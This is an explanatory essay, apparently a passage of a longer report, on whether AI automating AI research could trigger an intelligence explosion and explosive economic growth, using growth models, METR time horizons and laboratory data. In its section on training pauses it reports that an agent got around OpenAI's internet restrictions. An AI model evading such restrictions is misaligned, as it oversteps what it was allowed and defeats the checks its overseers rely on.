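Automating AI research would first produce a one-time jump in its speed. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that could train one in 2025 could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might be poor researchers at first. If an early system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand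 people. As efficiency improved, the same work would take less computing power. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and they guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two.

Whether progress would then speed up further depends on λ/β, which the paper describes as the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. Most of the paper's estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in each field.

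| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from limited data | 1.6 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant to today's AI, but its 90 per cent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1. Eth and Davidson calculated the last figure themselves and advise particular caution with it. They worked it out from two growth rates: the typical algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year over several decades, while the American programming workforce grew by about 7 per cent a year.

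Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks), and software progress gives AI new abilities as well as making old ones cheaper. Each of these might double the figure, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers had more computing power every year during the period studied, so they could run more experiments and try methods that work only in large models. To estimate progress with a fixed number of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. Progress would fade at the low end of that range and explode at the high end, and the adjustments behind it are mostly judgement.

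Software could improve very quickly for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ/β is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think that is perhaps similar to how much leading AI systems now improve in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. In their example of an explosion, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. That corresponds to a λ/β of 3, which is above their own range for fixed hardware. At 2, the top of that range, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 102 days if the first doubling again takes a month.

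How large an intelligence explosion gets depends on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for those limits to lie just above human level. People are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI able to do all AI research will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement.

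*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) tries to quantify this by running a simulation many times, drawing uncertain quantities, such as the distance to the limits of efficiency, from ranges of plausible values. Ord notes that this approach can also combine human and AI researchers, with AI's share rising as it becomes more efficient. To estimate the limits, one author asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the results. That author later agreed on LessWrong that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

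The limits greatly affect the size of the explosion but barely affect how long it lasts. If λ/β is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves a thousandfold in 99 days and a millionfold about three days later. Companies currently spend months training a leading model, so it is hard to see how AI could go through many generations in that time, with each designing and training the next.

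### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord's paper is about a problem with equations like Jones's, which treat improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, an AI has to find an improvement, and a person or an AI has to build it into a new system before that system can help find the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, a term biologists use for populations and epidemics.

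Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If growth is continuous, *A* becomes infinite after exactly one year, and its graph approaches a vertical line called a vertical asymptote. Now suppose *A* rises by *A*² in a single step at the end of each year. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite at every date because it has taken a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount. With steps of a day or a second, *A* would grow sooner but would still never become infinite, as long as the steps did not keep getting shorter.

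For *A* to reach infinity by some date, there must be infinitely many steps before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and they complete infinitely many doublings within four years. But if successive steps take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years, so there is no asymptote, even if every step improves AI by an enormous factor.

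Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the total time for all the steps is finite and the total gain from them is infinite. The gain per step need not grow, so if infinitely many steps fit into four years, adding 1 to *A* at each step is enough. But even an extremely large gain per step cannot produce an asymptote if the generation time shrinks too slowly for the total time to be finite.

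Even with continuous improvement, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord's main example is a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of *A*. That might happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, by learning from one another. The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially. Over equal periods, *A* might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The second doubling of *A* takes roughly 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long, the fourth 1/4 as long, and so on. These times add up without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, thought such growth more plausible than a vertical asymptote.

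If improvement is continuous, growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote is a narrow special case, and a little duplicated work or a slight increase in difficulty would prevent it. Ord argues that it becomes the default once each step takes time. It then occurs whenever the percentage gain per step keeps rising and the time per step cannot fall to zero.

Eth and Davidson had already considered training time as an obstacle. They answered that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the laboratory could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent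 it.

Ord accepts the arithmetic but doubts that generation times could keep falling. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that lets it use tools, take only seconds, but they change a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades to develop. AI could shorten all of these times, but he expects each to have some minimum.

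He doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite intelligence, so his result does not refute Eth and Davidson or anyone else on that point. But it does change the shape of the explosion. AI improves at the pace of human research at first, then faster as it takes over the work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential if each round still yields about the same percentage gain. Growth finally levels off as AI approaches its limits.

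The speed of the "much faster exponential" would depend on the minimum generation time. Suppose each generation makes AI software 50 per cent more efficient. If the minimum is three months, efficiency rises about fivefold a year, only slightly faster than the fourfold a year that Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time implies for today. If it is two weeks, efficiency rises about 38,000-fold a year. The continuous formula also becomes a poor guide once its doubling time is shorter than a generation. With a λ/β of 2 and a first doubling of a month, software improves only eightfold before the fourth doubling, which takes less than two weeks. Most of a simulated thousandfold or millionfold improvement would come later.

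Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. People would have little time to test one generation of AI or adapt to it before the next arrived.

His result also makes an explosion hard to recognise from the data. AI could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and continue that pattern for ever without reaching infinity, even though it looks like the approach to an asymptote. If a laboratory finds that Cunningham and colleagues' product is above 1 this year, that is some evidence for an explosion, but the product might fall next year, just as a product below 1 might rise. The choice of measure matters too. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes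 at a stated success rate. This could become infinite because the system had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still could not learn new skills on the job. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, since an explosion cannot continue for long unless those times shrink.

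## What measurements inside AI research show

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the product of three elasticities. Researchers have rough figures for two of them. The third, how much extra research a laboratory gets from a more capable AI, is almost unknown, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. By their calculation, acceleration would be self-sustaining if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since early 2025, when coding agents (AI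 systems that write and run programs on their own) came into use, and they think it is rising.

### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research from a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples every year, because staff numbers at leading laboratories and the world's supply of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Since efficiency and effort grow equally fast, the return is 1.

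The paper estimates how capability responds to algorithms by comparing models of different sizes. A model trained with ten times as much computing power scores about 15 points higher on the ECI, which is an elasticity of 6.5 on the logarithmic scale the formula uses. The paper applies the same elasticity to better algorithms.

The three factors must multiply to more than 1, so the unknown one must exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Suppose a one-point gain in a laboratory's AI raises research effort by 15 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about 15 per cent too, which adds roughly one more point, and the process repeats.

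The return of 1 is the least certain input. In a 2026 estimate that counts every stage of training, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be 32 per cent.

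### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the time, there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed its engineers for the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, and they estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points would be about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

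The fourfold figure is the engineers' own guess, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per ECI point. The calculation also combines one model's productivity gain with another model's ECI gain.

When engineers become more productive, a laboratory's total research effort also rises by a smaller proportion than their productivity, because research needs computing power as well as people. One study put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

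The paper suggests using laboratories' spending as another way to estimate the missing elasticity. Older studies imply that a one-point gain is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the previous model. At the top of that range, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold, while at the bottom even the whole budget would fall just short. No laboratory publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI.

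A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. At 9 per cent, each point gained from outside inputs such as more chips eventually brings another 0.56 of a point, which brings another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Progress would therefore settle at 2.3 times the speed that outside inputs alone would produce, but it would not keep accelerating by itself.

### Trends in capability

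If the feedback loop were strong enough to sustain an acceleration, the annual gain in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should grow. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. The difference between the two rates is too small to suggest an acceleration.

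Ordinary growth in inputs could explain that pace. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the ECI would rise by 16 to 18 points a year.

The other widely used trend is the time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 per cent.

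This horizon has grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR used to put the doubling time at seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because laboratories cannot keep raising the share of computing power they devote to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

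The ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence. Among the models METR has tested, the time horizon at 80 per cent success doubles with about every five points on the ECI. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to what METR finds.

Horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because METR had too few tasks that the best models fail. METR needs plenty of tasks on either side of the 50 per cent point to estimate where it lies. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and METR's confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR added the 16-hour warning in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Adding harder tasks helps, but it also slightly changes what METR is estimating, as METR (2026) acknowledged after the January revision.

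The doubling time is also a consistent measure of progress only if every doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 was in this easier range, so the later rise to several hours probably represents a larger improvement than the doubling times suggest.

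METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the tests as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. The tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

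Laboratories can train models on mathematics and code by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. This is much harder for decisions such as which line of research to pursue, where the answer may take months to emerge. If progress stays concentrated in work that computers can check, the time horizon could keep doubling while people still have to make the decisions that limit the pace of research.

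### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

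Anthropic set a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that threshold. Its estimates of the speedup then rose from at least 1.5 times in the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 report. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

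The cause of the speed-up is less clear. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that any of these could have sustained it for so long. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this on trust.

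Some economists and commentators attribute less of the acceleration to AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. That would explain why Anthropic's index accelerated while the best ECI score kept rising at about the same rate. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This could be true even if METR is right about training, because a laboratory also spends money on staff, data and experiments.

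METR warns that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Even if AI caused most of the doubling, the loop could still be below the threshold. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a product of about 0.4 would eventually produce that speedup, and the 9 per cent estimate corresponds to a product of 0.56. But research takes time to turn into better models, so the current speed may not yet reflect the loop's full strength.

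### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised what Claude led. Claude's share could rise much higher without research speeding up much, if people still had to do the slowest quarter of the work.

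OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's next target is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field.

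Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects had a similar result. Two projects are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since, but the failures fit METR's finding that judgement lags behind coding.

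Output can also overstate progress in coding itself. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One of METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. But another finds that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that pass the automatic tests in a standard coding benchmark. If engineers later have to rewrite much of the code they merge, the eightfold increase overstates their progress.

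Naam thinks data from real work show how misleading the benchmarks are. From figures released by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that AI correctly completes 80 per cent of research tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. Some gap is normal, because the people METR times are new to each task. An expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, but even that would explain only part of the gap.

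He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. This is harder to interpret, because staff choose which tasks to give the AI. As models improve, researchers may give them vaguer or harder jobs that would take a person the same time, so the success rate could stay flat even as the AI becomes more useful.

### Whether computing power limits research

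A laboratory with millions of AI researchers might still progress slowly, because most ideas in AI have to be tested on expensive chips. About 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

If testing an idea takes a week of one researcher's time and a week on 1,000 chips, a laboratory with 10,000 chips can test ten ideas a week. Another thousand researchers would not raise that number, though they might choose better ideas, design smaller experiments or stop hopeless ones early. Economists call researchers and chips complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. If they are strong complements, extra AI labour would soon add little to research, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research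 would weaken.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether computing power can substitute for researchers, using changes in its price relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories shift a larger share of their spending to chips as chips get cheaper, that suggests the two are substitutes. If the share falls, they are probably complements. The results depended on what counts as an experiment. The two looked like substitutes in one version of the model but like complements in the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

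Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu had data from only a few laboratories, and nobody knows how much larger experiments have to get as models grow. Laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, but that would be costly. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

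An experiment by METR suggests that returns to AI labour can diminish quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work on this costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The result comes from a single run on a small, heavily studied problem, where people may already have found most of the easy gains.

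METR found no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop was several times too weak to produce a takeoff. That fits the lower estimates above, since gains of 2 to 4 per cent per ECI point are between a seventh and a third of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

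The usual reply is that the loop is getting stronger, so an average since early 2025 understates its current strength. The engineers' estimates of their productivity gain rose from fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview to about sixfold with Mythos 5, then to twelvefold in October 2026 with an unreleased model. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the unreleased model, and the newer model scored fewer than five ECI points higher, the gain was above 15 per cent per point. But METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, because they come from informal polls and one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the whole company.

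Other evidence gives firmer reasons to expect the loop to strengthen. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that laboratories are spending much more of their research budgets on running AI, so each new model should add more to research. AI may also be getting better at deciding what to try. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. The 9 per cent average is therefore probably too low for 2027, provided the engineers were not exaggerating much.

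Pauses in training will make the trend harder to read, because they temporarily make progress look slower, and a cluster of delayed releases could then look like an acceleration. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

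The table compares what each measurement would probably show in the years before a fast or slow takeoff. All the measurements track AI research or capabilities, so none can show how quickly world output will respond.

| Signal | Expected before a fast takeoff | Expected in a slow takeoff | Latest reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Above 15% and rising | Below 15%, or above it only briefly | About 9% on average from early 2025 to mid-2026 | Relies on engineers' own estimates |
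| Best ECI score | More points each year | A steady or gently rising pace | 14 to 16 points a year, to September 2026 | Leaves out unreleased models |
| Speed of progress at Anthropic | Keeps rising after the first doubling | Rises, then settles | 1.9 times the earlier pace, October 2026 | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| METR time horizon | Doubling time keeps shrinking, including on tasks that need judgement | Steady doubling time, with judgement lagging | Doubles about every four months | Mostly tidy tasks; readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks used until mid-2026 |
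| 80% horizon on laboratories' own tasks | Grows from minutes to days within a year or two | Grows gradually | About 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI | Staff choose the tasks |
| Share of research that AI leads | Nears 100% as research speeds up | Rises, but human work still sets the pace | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Need for more chips | AI labour speeds up research on a fixed number of chips | Research slows unless chips increase | Inconclusive | Few laboratories and no controlled experiments |

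## From capable AI to an economy largely run by AI

A laboratory could automate nearly all of its own research while the rest of the economy changed little. Goods and services depend on many kinds of work, and making one kind almost free helps only as far as the others can keep up. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to do other parts of the work, such as deciding what the computer should calculate.

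### Weak links

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of AI and growth in which production requires many tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and automation means switching a task from people to machines. The tasks substitute poorly for one another. For example, a restaurant with fifty waiters and one cook serves few meals. Economists call the scarcest tasks weak links because they limit total output.

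The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can replace one task with another. If it is one half and a task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 5 per cent. Output then behaves like the average speed of a journey with equally long stretches, one for each task. A very fast stretch saves little time if the rest are slow.

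Suppose people do all the tasks at first, and AI then does half of them at no cost and in unlimited amounts. If the workers who used to do those tasks produce nothing more, output doubles, just as average speed doubles on a journey when half the distance takes no time. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many workers, and output doubles again, to four times what it was. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks, output rises tenfold if the workers don't move and a hundredfold if they do.

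In general, if AI does a share *m* of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution is σ, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *m*))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay put and (1/(1 − *m*))^(1/(1−σ)) when they move. Both formulas follow from the version of the model that Jones and Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gains much smaller.

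| Share of tasks AI does at no cost | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Automating the last tasks raises output the most. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks raises output at most fourfold, while going from 90 to 99 per cent raises it a further hundredfold. An AI that could do nine tenths of all work would therefore look nearly finished when most of the economic gain was still to come. Some of that gain would also be delayed because workers need years to retrain for a different occupation, such as from accountant to electrician.

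Jones and Tonetti apply the stay-put formula to today's economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. They also suppose that cognitive workers, physical workers, and owners of machines and buildings each earn a third of national income. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and by a factor of 3.4 if it is 0.75. The last figure is close to the fourfold gain in Davidson's model.

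These estimates assume that nothing else changes, which is unrealistic over a decade or more. In the middle case, output rises by half at once. If half of all workers do cognitive work and they all switch to physical work, the physical workforce doubles and output reaches twice its original level. If firms then keep investing until they again have as many machines and buildings per dollar of output as before, output could reach four times its original level after a few decades.

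### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30 per cent a year. They identify three reasons why it might: AI labour would bring back increasing returns to scale, the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself raise output sharply.

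Increasing returns come from ideas. If technology stays the same, twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce about twice as much. But if the number of researchers also doubles, they have more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. In a modern economy, higher output does not quickly produce more researchers, because a person takes decades to raise and educate, and richer families tend to have fewer children. But an AI worker is a program, so a company can copy it as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. Companies can then use the income from higher output to buy chips for more AI workers, which raise output further.

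If machines did every task, including building more machines, each improvement in the machines would permanently raise the growth rate. As long as people do some essential tasks, better machines can raise output only up to a limit set by the human work. Suppose that, under full automation, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the stock is worth 2.5 years of output. Firms invest a fifth of output each year, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out. New machines add 8 per cent to the stock (0.20 / 2.5), so it grows by 3 per cent a year. If better designs double what each machine produces, investing a fifth of output adds 16 per cent to the stock, and growth rises to 11 per cent. Another doubling raises growth to 27 per cent.

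Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), combines these mechanisms, and anyone can run it online. One part calculates how capable AI becomes from the computing power behind it, another calculates how many tasks that AI can automate, and a third calculates how much the economy grows and invests. The model includes adjustment costs, meaning that building chip factories in one year costs more than building the same number over two. Because users choose the assumptions, GATE is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how fast the economy will grow.

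*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where research in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help software researchers. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. Ord showed for AI research that an infinite result usually means the formula omits the time each step takes, so this finding is better read as very rapid growth. No laboratory has achieved the full automation of software research that the simulation assumes, but the result suggests that explosive growth could begin before AI can do most of the economy's work.

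### The economic feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues' original condition for self-sustaining acceleration covers only the loop inside AI research, with the number of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues then add the economic feedback loop, using Davidson and Halperin's results. More capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. AI progress speeds itself up if

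strength of the research loop + (response of output to AI capability × response of AI capability to spending) > 1

The strength of the research loop is the product from the original condition, and the two responses are also elasticities. The response to spending covers larger training runs, more data, and computing power for research. Neither loop has to exceed 1 by itself. For example, strengths of 0.6 for the research loop and 0.5 for the economic loop are enough together. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the condition in everyday terms: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

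Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this larger condition to future work, but their figures allow a rough check. The generous estimate of a 9 per cent research gain per ECI point gave the research loop a strength of 0.56, so the economic loop has to supply the other 0.44. If we count only larger training runs, that requires output to rise by about 7 per cent per ECI point. World output grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, while the best ECI score rises by about 15 points. Even if AI were responsible for all of the world's growth, output would rise by about 0.2 per cent per point, roughly a thirtieth of the required amount.

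"Output" in the formula can also mean the revenue of one AI company, which can use it to buy more chips even if the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Cunningham and colleagues think this smaller loop is obviously at work already. They estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, which is between 7 and 8 per cent per ECI point and just enough to bring the combined strength of the research and revenue loops to 1. But some of that growth would have happened without better models, as customers found uses for the existing ones, and 0.56 is probably too high for the research loop. The combined strength is therefore likely to be below 1, though closer to it than the research loop would be alone.

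A company also cannot triple its revenue every year for long in a world economy that grows by 3 per cent a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. If it tripled every year, it would exceed today's world output in less than seven years. Long before then, either AI would have to raise world output substantially or the company's growth would slow. Cunningham and colleagues quote the phrase "run out of GDP" for the point when the economy can no longer pay for ever larger investments in AI.

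### Narrow and broad capability

AI might become excellent at AI research and remain mediocre at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capability, which helps find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which raises economic output. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only narrow capability, so algorithms could improve faster and faster without economic growth speeding up.

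Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each algorithmic improvement helps with other work, and on whether that benefit shrinks as algorithms get better. For example, the first tenfold improvement in algorithms might take 24 months and add 16 points to a measure of broad capability, the second might take 12 months and add 8 points, and the third might take 6 months and add 4. Research would double in speed each time, but broad capability would rise by two thirds of a point a month throughout. If each improvement added 16 points instead, broad capability would accelerate along with research.

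Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would occur mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software, mathematics and games. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement is consistent with this view. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even unlimited software would directly add only about 2 per cent to output.

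Narrow progress could still lead to a rapid rise in broad capability. An AI that is good only at improving benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns a new job from a few examples, as people do. A narrow system could also be dangerous even if it adds little to growth. Jones notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because damaging a single link can break the whole chain. For example, someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might be able to hack the financial system.

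### How long weak links could delay growth

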